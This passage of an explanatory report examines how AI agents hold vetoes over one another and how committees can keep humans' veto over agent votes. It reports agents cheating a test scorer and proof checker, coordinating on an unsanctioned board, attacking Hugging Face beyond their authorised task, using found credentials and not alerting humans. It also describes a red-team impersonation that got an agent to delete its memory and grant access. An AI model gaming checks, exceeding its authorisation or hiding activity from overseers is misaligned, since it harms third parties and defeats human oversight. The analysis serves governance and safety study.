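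Some agents report others without a special reward. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to cheat the checking software. The trick spread through the group, but other agents examined the suspicious proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints. These agents could check the proofs themselves, whereas an agent that suspects a voting deal may have no evidence except that the others agreed.

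## Vetoes that agents held over one another in the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents whose message board prompted Check Point's experiment had also begun to veto one another's actions. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program by a prescribed route. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, found a way to leave one another messages, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

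The main outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

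### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were working on the same files and systems, so they needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. They settled on a handful of words. Wijk and colleagues don't define them formally, but their examples suggest these meanings:

| Word | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| Assignment | A task that one agent gives another |
| Owner | The agent in charge of a file, a system or a line of work |
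| Hold | A request to leave something alone, or a promise by the sender to do so |
| Go | Permission to take a step |
| Veto | An objection to a step that someone has proposed |
| Stop | A call to break off work |

Any agent that could post on the board could apparently use any of these words. Some agents had more influence than others. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But Wijk and colleagues do not describe any rule that reserved vetoes for coordinators or owners, or any list of agents entitled to object.

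The board also had no way to verify who had written a message. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. One announced that future "go" messages would need a signature. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had published the key, and one agent could publish several keys.

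It isn't clear how common vetoes were. Software sorted about 3,800 messages, or one in twenty of those it could classify, into a category called "coordination", which included vetoes along with plans, assignments and confirmations. The software classified each message by how it began, so it would have missed a veto in the middle of a reply.

### One objection, with silence as consent

The agents treated a veto as a binding objection rather than a vote. Wijk and colleagues describe no ballot, quota or tally. An agent typically announced what it planned to do and went ahead unless another agent objected.

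This resembles unanimity, except that on the board an absent agent lost its chance to object instead of holding up the decision.

In one case the convention worked fairly well. A team of agents had prepared a replacement for one of the test programs, and their stored copy disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It noted that the consensus was to go ahead, though some of the team wanted to wait. It then looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. No veto came, so it uploaded the copy. The owner later returned, thanked it and promised not to make changes itself. The agents were still trying to cheat the test, so the procedure protected only their own teamwork.

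Another agent made a proposal with higher stakes and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied, and the proposal went ahead. The board received roughly ten messages and files a minute on average, so another agent would have had to notice the proposal among them, understand it and answer almost at once. A veto with such a short deadline offers little protection, even if the rules make it binding.

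Wijk and colleagues don't report how often agents followed the conventions. They write that the conventions' effectiveness "varied", and that in many cases agents seemed to follow them reasonably. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold, but decided to keep to it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold, and prepared to change it back and post a veto. The investigation describes nothing that would have physically prevented an agent from ignoring an objection.

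Some agents also took the absence of a hold as permission. One had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service and reasoned that it was free to find out what they gave access to, because the board had not prohibited it. The agent relied on its peers' lack of objection, although the account's owners had never given permission.

Several of the warnings on the board protected the agents' own work. When one agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never came back, others told everyone not to repeat it, and agents became much more cautious about similar tests. The agents had a selfish reason to comply with these warnings, which they would not have with a veto on behalf of an outsider.

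### The email that an agent decided not to send

The clearest case of an agent obeying a veto involved an outsider. An agent had gained access to email credentials on a compromised system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), so it posted its finding to the board and asked for "CONSENT_or_VETO".

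Another agent judged that the email would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering, and vetoed it. The first agent concluded: "Clear VETO, do not email." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives the same account, and the primary report supports it, though it says only that the agent "seemed to" heed the veto.

One peer's objection was enough to stop the email, and neither agent asked how many others agreed. But the agent that wanted to send the email was easy to stop, because it already suspected that doing so was wrong and had asked for an objection before acting. The case doesn't show that a veto would have stopped an agent that was confident in its plan or had already begun to carry it out.

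The objector was itself helping with the operation. The first agent identified it in its notes as 38148C, apparently the same agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and later the weakness that set off the main attack. It advised getting the data directly through Hugging Face instead of by email. The veto kept one person from receiving a deceptive message but didn't stop the rest of the operation.

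At least one agent went further, recognising the activity as malicious and deciding to take no part in it. Wijk and colleagues don't report that it tried to stop anyone else, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. The agent's refusal wasn't a veto, because it didn't bind the others.

### Why no agent told the humans

The vetoed email asked a stranger for access and would not have reported the attack. Axios describes the veto under the heading "Nobody told the humans", which a reader might wrongly take to mean that agents vetoed a plan to alert people.

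Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour by agents. They found between three and six genuine examples, and none of these agents alerted a human. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority. One of them found a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment.

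The investigators record no case in which a peer objected to telling humans. This is weak evidence that peers would have allowed it, because an agent that only considers an idea privately gives the others nothing to veto. The closest example is an agent that thought about keeping a technique off the board, in case widespread use led someone to fix the weakness. No other agent had asked it to keep the technique secret.

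The agents that turned to the board took their concerns to the wrong place. Their peers could tell them to wait or stop, but the people responsible for the test never heard the concerns.

### No human had a seat

In this incident, instances of OpenAI's own models held the veto. No human was on the board and no one was counting votes, so the agents didn't outvote a human. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. A peer's objection therefore usually came from the same base model as the agent receiving it. In the email case, the objecting agent gave the same reason that had already worried the agent asking.

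The humans had in effect said no in advance, because the instructions for each task allowed only one route into the practice program. Many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote. Large numbers of agents broke that limit anyway, yet one dropped a plan when a peer objected. A specific objection made just before an action may have more effect than a general instruction. Agents also broke one another's holds, so this case does not show that they respect peers more than people.

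The agents' willingness to obey one another may also come from training. OpenAI writes that it let models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and evaluation samples. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents accepted requests from the board, but the investigation didn't cover this. If this explanation is right, agents with different training might ignore such conventions.

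People eventually stopped the attack when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, which didn't require anyone's agreement on the board. Activity had already fallen by then, since a large share of the agents had stopped running early on July 12, probably because of an outside process that the investigators couldn't identify.

None of this tests a formal voting scheme. The board had no fixed membership from which to calculate a majority or a blocking minority. Many of its roughly 1,200 participants were instances of one model, but the participants did not vote, so the instances gained no extra votes from their number. Wijk and colleagues also describe no case in which one agent vetoed a plan that a large group wanted to carry out and the group had to decide whose view prevailed. That would have been the closest parallel to a person's veto in a committee.

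If the release committee adopted the board's convention, any of its four people could in principle stop the release with a single objection, provided they saw the proposal before the countdown ended and the six agents chose to comply. The incident suggests that agents can develop such a convention without being told to, but follow it inconsistently.

### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and limited the period it covered. The analysis officially covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Agents had used unsanctioned boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The analysis excluded both episodes and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

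The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main board, which they believe covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. They had no access to the internal model that most of the agents ran on, so they couldn't test how it would respond to a veto under other conditions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Several passages about holds and vetoes are therefore paraphrases, including the reasoning of the agent that vetoed the email. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies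 from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments during editing.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They had little time to read the results of their search for team structures and coordination, which probably contained more evidence about vetoes.

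Critics said the investigation should not be called independent, because the company being investigated chose the questions, could redact the answers and could refuse access next time. Some also objected to relying on a model that had taken part, since it might cover for the others. They mostly blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, though one commenter noted in OpenAI's defence that it had twice invited the team back when its data was insufficient.

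These objections matter less for the email case, because the report quotes both the request and the decision to obey it, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the story told. They matter more for claims that something was rare or didn't happen, because a short investigation with a restricted scope and an unreliable analyst could easily have missed a few cases in which agents discouraged one another from telling humans.

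## Tying votes and vetoes to verified identities

The agents on OpenAI's message board could sign their messages but had no list of members to check the signatures against. A committee can do better by deciding in advance who counts as a voter and checking each ballot against that decision.

### What counts as one voter

Suppose two outside companies each run three of the six agents on the release committee. The agents use three different sets of weights (the learned numbers that make up a base model), and five people instruct them, because one person looks after two agents. All six agents vote for the release, and the four people on the committee vote against it. Under a simple majority, the result depends on what the rules count:

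| One vote for each | "Yes" votes from the agents' side | "No" votes from the four people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | 6 | 4 | Release passes |
| Set of weights | 3 | 4 | Release fails |
| Company that operates agents | 2 | 4 | Release fails |
| Human principal | 5 | 4 | Release passes |

If each company gets one vote, the people hold four of the six votes. They can block the release even if one of them changes sides, because a 3 to 3 tie isn't a majority. They can also pass their own proposals, even under the two-thirds rule.

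However, this rule counts the agents by company and the people individually. If it counted people by company too, and all four worked for the company that makes the software, they would share one vote and the release would pass by 2 to 1. A committee that wants four separate human votes should therefore state that the people sit as individuals, not as representatives of their employer.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of an agent's identity: its model, its configuration, the running process, and the authority someone has delegated to it. The first three are poor units for voting.

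Software can identify a running process fairly precisely by giving it a short-lived certificate. But thousands of processes can share one configuration, so if each process gets a vote, whoever starts the most processes gets the most votes. Giving each configuration one vote has the same problem, since an operator can create a new configuration by changing a word in the agent's instructions.

Allowing one vote per distinct set of weights stops exact copies from adding votes, but like voting by model family, it makes unrelated principals who chose the same model share a vote. It is also hard to enforce. Developers publish descriptions of their models, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that these don't prove that a deployed model matches its description. A slightly altered model could also pass as a new voter.

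Companies and people are harder to create than agents, but giving each of them one vote causes other errors. One company may host agents for thousands of unrelated customers, who would all share a single vote. If the rule instead counts the people who instruct the agents, a firm could get ten votes by having ten employees instruct one agent each, while someone who works alone gets one. A committee member who also runs an agent would have two votes unless the rules count that person only once.

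Votes should be counted per person or per organisation, depending on whom the vote is meant to represent. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal standing of their own and derive their identity from a human or organisational principal. A principal can also answer for a vote after the agent that cast it has stopped running.

Many organisations couldn't yet apply any of these rules reliably. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If three agents share a key, nobody can tell from the key which of them voted.

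### Registration and signed credentials

To tie votes to principals, the committee needs a registrar to keep the roll of voters. The registrar checks each principal's identity and records its name, number of votes and public key. The principal uses the matching private key to sign a credential that names an agent as its voter on this committee until a certain date. Anyone can check the signature with the public key.

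When a ballot arrives, the voting software takes four steps:

1. It checks that the named agent signed the ballot.
2. It checks that the principal signed the agent's credential and that the credential is still valid.
3. It looks up the principal on the roll.
4. It rejects the ballot if that principal has already voted.

The fourth step removes the advantage of copies, because only one ballot counts even if ten instances with the same credential each send one. If the instances disagree, the fastest would decide the principal's vote, so it is better for the principal to name one instance in advance.

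Signatures alone don't prevent someone from registering under many names. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that an outsider can't pass as a registered agent if nobody can forge signatures. The paper says this theorem doesn't cover the mass creation of new, individually valid identities, and it relies on the cost of registering to limit that.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system that accepts an agent only if it is tied to a user with a verified legal identity, and stores the link on a blockchain. An operator who wants ten votes then needs ten verified legal identities. This deters an attack only if those identities cost more than the votes are worth.

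Xia and colleagues say that the harder half of agent registration is preventing one operator from posing as many. They suggest that a registry might recognise distinct agents by model fingerprints, operators' statements or deposits of money, but they find that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

### Sub-agents that inherit no vote

A voting agent may start other agents to help it, and the committee has to prevent them from voting too. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a detailed way to record such delegation. It is an Internet-Draft, dated 4 September 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document, not an adopted standard, and this one expires on 4 March 2027.

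Under the draft, a registry lists people, operators and agents with their public keys. An agent acts under a mandate, a signed token that permits certain actions on one particular item of work. To start a sub-agent, it has to ask a central enforcement program, which proceeds as follows:

- It checks that the sub-agent's tools and permitted actions don't go beyond those of the parent agent.
- It checks that the parent may create another level of sub-agents. The number of levels allowed falls each time, so the chain has to end.
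- It issues an identity that lasts for one session and doesn't become a permanent entry in the registry.
- It signs and stores a record of all this before the sub-agent starts work.

Sato calls the limit on actions the narrowing property. It keeps authority from growing as agents pass it on, but it wouldn't stop an agent from multiplying its vote by passing it to several workers at once.

The draft covers dividing up work, not elections, and its "quorum" is the number of parallel tasks that must finish. A committee that adopted the scheme would therefore need to add a rule that no sub-agent's mandate may include voting. The stored records would help enforce this rule, because the voting software could use them to trace any sub-agent back to the principal at the top of the chain.

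Under the draft, revoking an agent's mandate can also revoke those of all its sub-agents in a single step. Agents that are already running may not receive the message for up to 30 seconds, the recommended limit within one region, and could still vote during that time. The draft requires checking the list of revoked mandates before an irreversible action takes effect, and a committee could run the same check before counting a ballot.

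Quick revocation can be abused. Under the draft, a report that an attacker has compromised an agent immediately ends the agent's session and those of its sub-agents, and they can't continue until a human principal authorises it. Sato warns that false reports could be used to shut down legitimate agents. If two agents had sided with the people in a close vote, a false report against one of them could remove a vote the people needed.

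### Proof of personhood

A registrar who knows all the committee members doesn't need elaborate checks to establish that four members are four different people. This is much harder in an open vote, where strangers can register. Proof of personhood is a way to give each human at most one basic credential. Reid and colleagues recommend tying each person's agents to that credential, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

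According to Xia and colleagues, existing methods use physical features, such as a body scan, or a network of social connections to establish that a person is unique. Reid and colleagues say that checks based on official documents, phone numbers and credit cards are not easy to scale.

None of these methods can show that two agents are distinct, because an agent has no body and is easy to copy. They can only count the people behind the agents, and on Moltbook there were far fewer people than agents.

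The same credential can keep an agent from outvoting its principal. If a person and their agent share one vote, the software can let the person's ballot replace the agent's until voting closes. But proof of personhood doesn't establish that the person made the decision, because someone may let an agent use the credential and never look at the proposals.

### A voter roll frozen in advance

Extra votes are most useful to an operator who knows how many are needed. A committee can make that number harder to predict by freezing its roll before members know what they will vote on. In the earlier example, two extra copies were enough to defeat the four people under a two-thirds rule. If the roll had closed before anyone knew of the release, an operator would have had to register the copies without knowing whether two would be enough.

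A committee could close its voter roll on fixed dates, or let new members vote only on proposals submitted at least a month after they registered. Freezing the roll on the day someone submits a proposal is too late, because the proposer knew about it earlier and could already have registered extra voters. A DAO could similarly count only the tokens each voter held on a date before the proposal.

The committee also has to decide whether to keep counting someone who leaves the roll after it closes. Suppose the registrar withdraws one person's credential during the vote on the release. As with an abstention, the six agents then reach two thirds if the committee counts nine members, but not if it still counts ten. Keeping the original total prevents anyone from passing a proposal by removing opponents, but it makes proposals harder to pass when members leave for good reasons.

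Freezing the roll doesn't stop an operator from registering spare agents months ahead, and it doesn't help if the roll was already full of copies when it closed. It also shuts out honest newcomers, who may be affected by a decision as much as anyone else. A freeze works best alongside identity checks.

### Weighting votes by stake

Some systems avoid the need to verify identities by weighting votes by each voter's stake. Where votes are proportional to tokens, as in most DAOs, copies add no voting power, but wealthier holders may outvote the people. Suppose each of the four people has 100 tokens and each of the two companies has 300. Together, the companies control 600 of the 1,000 tokens and can win any simple majority vote.

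A rule that favours smaller holders can correct this only if the voting system can identify accounts that belong to the same holder. Suppose a voter's power is the square root of the number of tokens held. Each person then has 10 votes and each company about 17.3, so the people win by 40 to 34.6. But if each company divides its tokens equally among its three agents, the six agents have 10 votes each and the companies win by 60 to 40. A large holder can also get around a cap on each account's voting power by opening more accounts.

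A committee could instead ask for a deposit with each vote, which the voter forfeits if caught cheating. An operator running thirty fake voters would then need thirty deposits. However, an operator who isn't caught gets the money back and loses only the use of it for a time. People who can't afford the deposit can't vote.

### Weighting votes by reputation

A committee can also give more weight to voters with good records. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes such a system for agents that decide which items to accept into a shared store of knowledge. If no one objects to an item within a few hours, it is accepted. One objection sends the item to a vote rather than blocking it. Reviewers may discuss the item before voting, and they vote without seeing one another's choices.

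A voter's weight combines its own record with a score based on how much other trusted agents trust it. The record is the share of the voter's marks that are good. Each voter starts with one good mark and one bad mark, and gains another mark after each decision. New voters get only a minimum weight until they have taken part often enough.

Johnson tested the voting part of this design in a simulation with 100 simple programs. Some judged items honestly, while others approved everything, copied the voter with the best reputation, malfunctioned, or manipulated votes. One type behaved well until it had earned trust, then exploited that trust. Each run had 1,000 items, with five reviewers per item. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted items that were actually good.

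| | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 40% | 25% |
| Agents that manipulate votes or exploit earned trust | 15% | 30% |
| Precision of the full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Precision of a plain majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full system without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full system without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

As honest agents became scarcer, the full system lost 1.9 points of precision and the majority vote lost 5.1, so the system's lead grew from 3.5 points to 6.7. Reputation weighting accounts for nearly all of this lead, since removing it brought the system down to the majority vote's level.

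Hiding the votes mattered even more. When the votes were visible, the system did worse than the plain majority vote, which seems to have used hidden votes too. A committee could get this benefit by holding a simultaneous ballot, without scoring its members.

The results are a weak guide to real committees. The simulation used no language models and tested only two mixes of agents. It also never applied the penalties that Johnson designed for misbehaviour. Even with the full system, nearly one in five accepted items fell short of the standard.

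Johnson also replayed real ratings from Community Notes, a programme in which users of the social network X rate notes added to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the system matched the programme's own verdict 99.5% of the time, against 98.0% for a majority vote. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse than a majority vote, at 95.0% against 98.2%. Reputation may therefore be more useful in small groups, though these were human raters and the differences are small.

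The main danger for a human minority is how voters earn their reputation. The simulation usually counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the weighted majority, so being outvoted lowers a voter's score. Suppose the six agents on the release committee win ten decisions in a row, and each of the four people disagrees with them on six. Using only the voters' own records, each agent's score is then 11/12 and each person's is 5/12. The people's share of the voting power falls from 40% to about 23%, which is too little to block a decision even under the two-thirds rule.

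The people might have been right all six times. The system partly remedies this by heavily penalising everyone who approved an item that a later dispute removes. But the penalty comes only after the mistake is discovered, when a bad release may already have done its harm. Johnson argues that honest voters gain influence over time, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes they already hold most of the weight.

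Low weights for newcomers don't stop mass registration either. If a new voter has a tenth of an established member's weight, 41 new agents outweigh four people with full weight. Johnson accepts that thousands of easily created identities could overwhelm the system, that a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker, and that the system wasn't tested against a simulated attack of this kind. Reid and colleagues add that one party's fake identities can build reputations by reporting good experiences with one another. Johnson's system limits this by tracing trust back to agents that administrators have endorsed, which gives those administrators considerable influence over who counts.

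### Bought identities, front organisations and altered agents

An identity check at registration doesn't show who is using the identity on the day of the vote. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever has a private key on a blockchain has the authority that goes with it, so that authority can be transferred with the key. A principal could sell the key to a vote, or a thief could take it, and the ballot would still pass every check. A secret ballot usually makes such sales hard to enforce, but it doesn't help when the buyer has the key and can cast the vote directly.

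Splitting a key so that several parties have to sign makes it harder to steal. A committee with a registrar can also cancel a stolen key if the owner notices the theft in time. Neither measure does much to stop an owner from selling a key.

Front organisations can defeat a rule of one vote per company. If two companies vote "yes" and four people vote "no", adding three front companies that vote "yes" would pass the release by 5 to 4, and adding six would meet the two-thirds threshold. A registrar who only confirms that each company legally exists will accept all of them if they are legally registered. The rules could count companies under common ownership as one voter, but the registrar would then have to find out who owns them, and owners can put companies in other people's names.

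Operators can easily copy an agent and alter the copy. Copying gains them no extra votes if votes belong to principals, but a registered agent may still change after its principal has approved it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, and that an attacker can change an agent's behaviour by planting instructions, without modifying the model.

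The registrar could record a fingerprint of the agent's model and instructions and cancel the credential if either changes. That would catch unauthorised changes, but every routine update would leave the principal without a vote until someone registered the agent again. It also wouldn't catch instructions planted in a document that the agent reads before voting. It would be simpler to show principals how their agents have voted and let them correct the ballot before the count.

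### Privacy and the registrar's power

To check that nobody votes twice, a registry may collect information that voters would prefer to keep private. A roll that links people to their agents and ballots could reveal how everyone voted and expose dissenters to pressure. The risk is greater if the registry holds face or eye scans, which people can't replace after a leak.

Cryptography can reduce how much information people have to share. *Binding Agent ID* relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let users show that they have passed an identity check without revealing the details. Johnson mentions anonymous ballots that let each agent confirm that its vote was counted. But if nobody can link ballots to voters, the committee can't look for agents that always vote as a bloc.

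The registrar also gains power over the result. A dishonest registrar could add fake members, delay an opponent's registration or cancel a credential just before a close vote. Xia and colleagues therefore want a way to establish that agents are distinct without trusting a single registrar. Reid and colleagues warn that agents might attack or take over the infrastructure meant to verify them.

The committee could require two registrars, one chosen by the people and one by the agents' principals, to approve every change to the roll. It could also publish the roll before each vote, so members have time to object. Publication works better if the roll contains real names, so the committee has to give up some privacy to keep the registrars honest. Requiring both registrars' approval also lets either of them keep a new member out.

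### The veto holder needs a verified identity too

If one person can stop a decision, an attacker may find it easier to impersonate that person than to create a majority. An impostor could block a decision with a false veto or announce that the real veto holder has withdrawn an objection.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an agent that fell for a similar deception. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on the open-source software OpenClaw and talked to people mainly through the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner named Chris, who was supposed to have the final say over it.

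A researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and made requests that only the owner should make. In the channel where the two had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as its owner, apparently because of the name and the tone of the messages. It complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that stored its memory and instructions, and give someone else administrative access.

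In another test, Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave a server because a researcher claimed to feel violated by its presence. When its owner, the real Chris, told it to stay, it agreed at once. A human veto is supposed to reverse a decision immediately like this, but the owner's power to do so also gave others a reason to impersonate him.

The impersonation shows that this failure can happen, but it doesn't establish how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and their set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says its agents aren't meant for use by several people. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. They caution that this works only on Discord and that agents working across several services may have no such stable ID.

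The release committee should never accept a display name or a familiar writing style as proof of who cast or withdrew a veto. Its roll should list each veto holder's public key, and the software that carries out the release should itself check the signature on every veto or withdrawal, whichever channel the message came through. Leaving the check to the agents is riskier, since at least one agent on OpenAI's message board skipped it.

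The list of veto holders also needs protection. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than its owner persuaded Ash to keep a "constitution" in an online document that outsiders could edit, and later added malicious instructions to it. If the release committee kept its list of veto holders in such a document, an attacker could add themselves as a veto holder without impersonating anyone.

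Strict checks could also block a genuine veto, because a person who has lost a key or is travelling without it may be unable to stop a release in time. The committee could treat an unverified objection as a short pause while someone contacts the veto holder another way, and ignore any unverified message that withdraws an objection. An impostor could then delay a release but not approve it. The committee would have to limit the number of pauses to prevent endless delay.

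## Reserving the veto for named people

Once the release committee can verify who is objecting, its rules can make that person's objection final. A release then needs enough "yes" votes and no veto from anyone on a short list of named people. The argument that agents can't outvote those people has three premises:

1. Under a rule that only counts votes, a proposal passes once enough members vote "yes".
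2. "Yes" votes can multiply without any new judgment behind them, because operators can add copies and agents can share a mistake or vote as a bloc.
3. A named person's veto isn't part of the count, so extra "yes" votes leave it in force.

If all three conditions hold, copies can't outvote the veto. Six agents and thirty copies would beat the four people 36 to 4, but the release would still fail if a veto holder objected.

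The bounds on fake voters don't rule out a veto reserved for named people, because they assume that genuine and fake voters look alike, and a named veto depends on recognising its holders. However, agents can still block a withdrawal that all four people want, since a veto can't supply missing "yes" votes.

In practice, the third premise also requires that the holder hears of the proposal in time, that a veto blocks the software that carries out the release, and that the agents cannot vote the veto away. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice and not just fitting a button. The rules have to specify what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts.

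### Holders and substitutes

Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though some were willing to help. He later died. When a veto is reserved for a named person, that person at least knows they are responsible for it.

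Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that responsibility for military uses of AI research is so dispersed among universities, funders and companies that nobody has both the authority and the obligation to refuse. In their simple model, a chain of six actors leaves 13% of responsibility enforceable, and a binding veto raises this to 100%. The 100% figure is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that vetoes work.

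A single holder may be ill or asleep when the agents propose a release. Suppose each of the four people is available in time for 70% of decisions, recognises every bad release when available, and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. If they act independently, the number of objections needed for a veto makes a large difference:

| Who can veto | Bad releases that get through | Good releases blocked | People an agent must win over to prevent a veto |
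|---|---|---|---|
| One named holder | 30% | 5% | 1 |
| Any one of the four | 0.8% | 18.5% | 4 |
| Any two of the four together | 8.4% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Any three of the four together | 34.8% | 0.05% | 2 |

People's absences and mistakes are correlated in practice, which would reduce the differences between these rows. Requiring two objections looks like a reasonable compromise for ordinary releases. Where a bad release could do irreversible harm, letting any one person block a release is probably worth the extra blocked releases.

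If only one person holds the veto, the rules should name substitutes in order and pass the veto to the next one automatically when the holder doesn't confirm receipt of a proposal. The substitutes should be people, and the committee shouldn't choose them by vote. Otherwise the six agents could appoint one of themselves.

### Which decisions the veto covers

A veto is safer if the decisions it covers are defined by their effects, such as any change to the software that customers use, and if its holder decides doubtful cases. Agents could avoid a veto over "releases" by calling the next release a maintenance update, while a veto over everything would let one person halt all the committee's work.

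The rules could also limit the grounds for a veto. The closest experiment is in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), a small single-author study. One language model proposed one of seven options and another reviewed the proposal. The task was to find the option with the best overall result among those that satisfied a protected constraint, such as keeping one party's losses below a limit.

Ali compared two rules using the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever the software could read the recommendation. Under the narrow rule, which Ali calls an evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommendation didn't. Software checked the reviewer's figures.

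The tests used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. With each model, broad override spoiled 85 of the 96 policy-choice tasks where the original proposal was already correct. The gate spoiled none, but the broad override result is more informative because the gate's rule guarantees its result, since nobody can correctly show a violation in a correct proposal.

The gate did worse than broad override when a proposal met the constraint but wasn't the best option. On the policy tasks, broad override found the best option in 2 of 96 such cases with Qwen and 6 with Mistral, and the gate blocked all of these improvements. On a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects within a budget, the gate lowered the share of best choices in such cases by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. A narrow rule is therefore a poor choice when most proposals are acceptable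 but could be better and the reviewer is good at improving them.

In a follow-up, Ali let the reviewer retain a proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with incorrect ones. Neither model escalated any case, so a committee shouldn't count on a reviewing agent to call in a person.

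Ali's reviewer was a model that replaced decisions, whereas a human veto holder only blocks them. A mistaken veto can't impose a worse release, but it can keep the company on an old version that is worse than the one blocked. An evidence gate would also prevent a person from stopping a danger that nobody had written into the rules. It would make sense for the release committee to treat a veto as final when its grounds can be checked, such as a failed security test. Other objections would block the release until people outside the committee had reviewed them.

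### Silence, deadlines and expiry

A veto holder who doesn't answer may have no objection or may not have seen the proposal, so the rules must say whether silence counts as consent or refusal. Suppose the committee receives 100 proposals a month, five of them bad, and the holder judges correctly but answers only 90% in time. On average, counting silence as consent lets one bad proposal through every two months, while counting it as refusal delays 9.5 good proposals a month.

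Refusal is the better default here if one bad proposal does more harm than 19 delays. That figure depends only on the ratio of good to bad proposals, so it doesn't change if the veto holder responds faster or slower. Silence should therefore usually mean refusal for a release that the company can't undo, but consent makes more sense for a change to a test system that anyone can reverse.

If silence counts as refusal, a proposal needs the holder's approval to pass, which removes an incentive to keep the holder from hearing about it. If silence counts as consent, agents can resubmit a vetoed proposal until the holder misses it. When the holder has a 90% chance of answering each time, a proposal submitted ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. A veto should therefore cover substantially similar proposals for a set period.

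The time allowed for a veto should start when the holder or a substitute confirms receipt of the proposal, not when an agent sends it. It has to be long enough to read the evidence and test a disputed point. A 40-second countdown, like the one on OpenAI's message board, is too short. If a security fix can't wait, the rules could allow an emergency release that lapses after two days unless the holder approves it.

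Expiry can also extend the veto to software already in use. If each approval lasts 90 days, keeping the software running after that requires a new decision, which the holder can veto. The holder also needs a separate power to halt the software, because a danger that appears on the second day can't wait for the approval to expire. The rules for that power should specify who decides when the software may run again and what state it goes into when halted, since switching it off may be dangerous if a hospital depends on it.

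### Whether agents honour a stop signal

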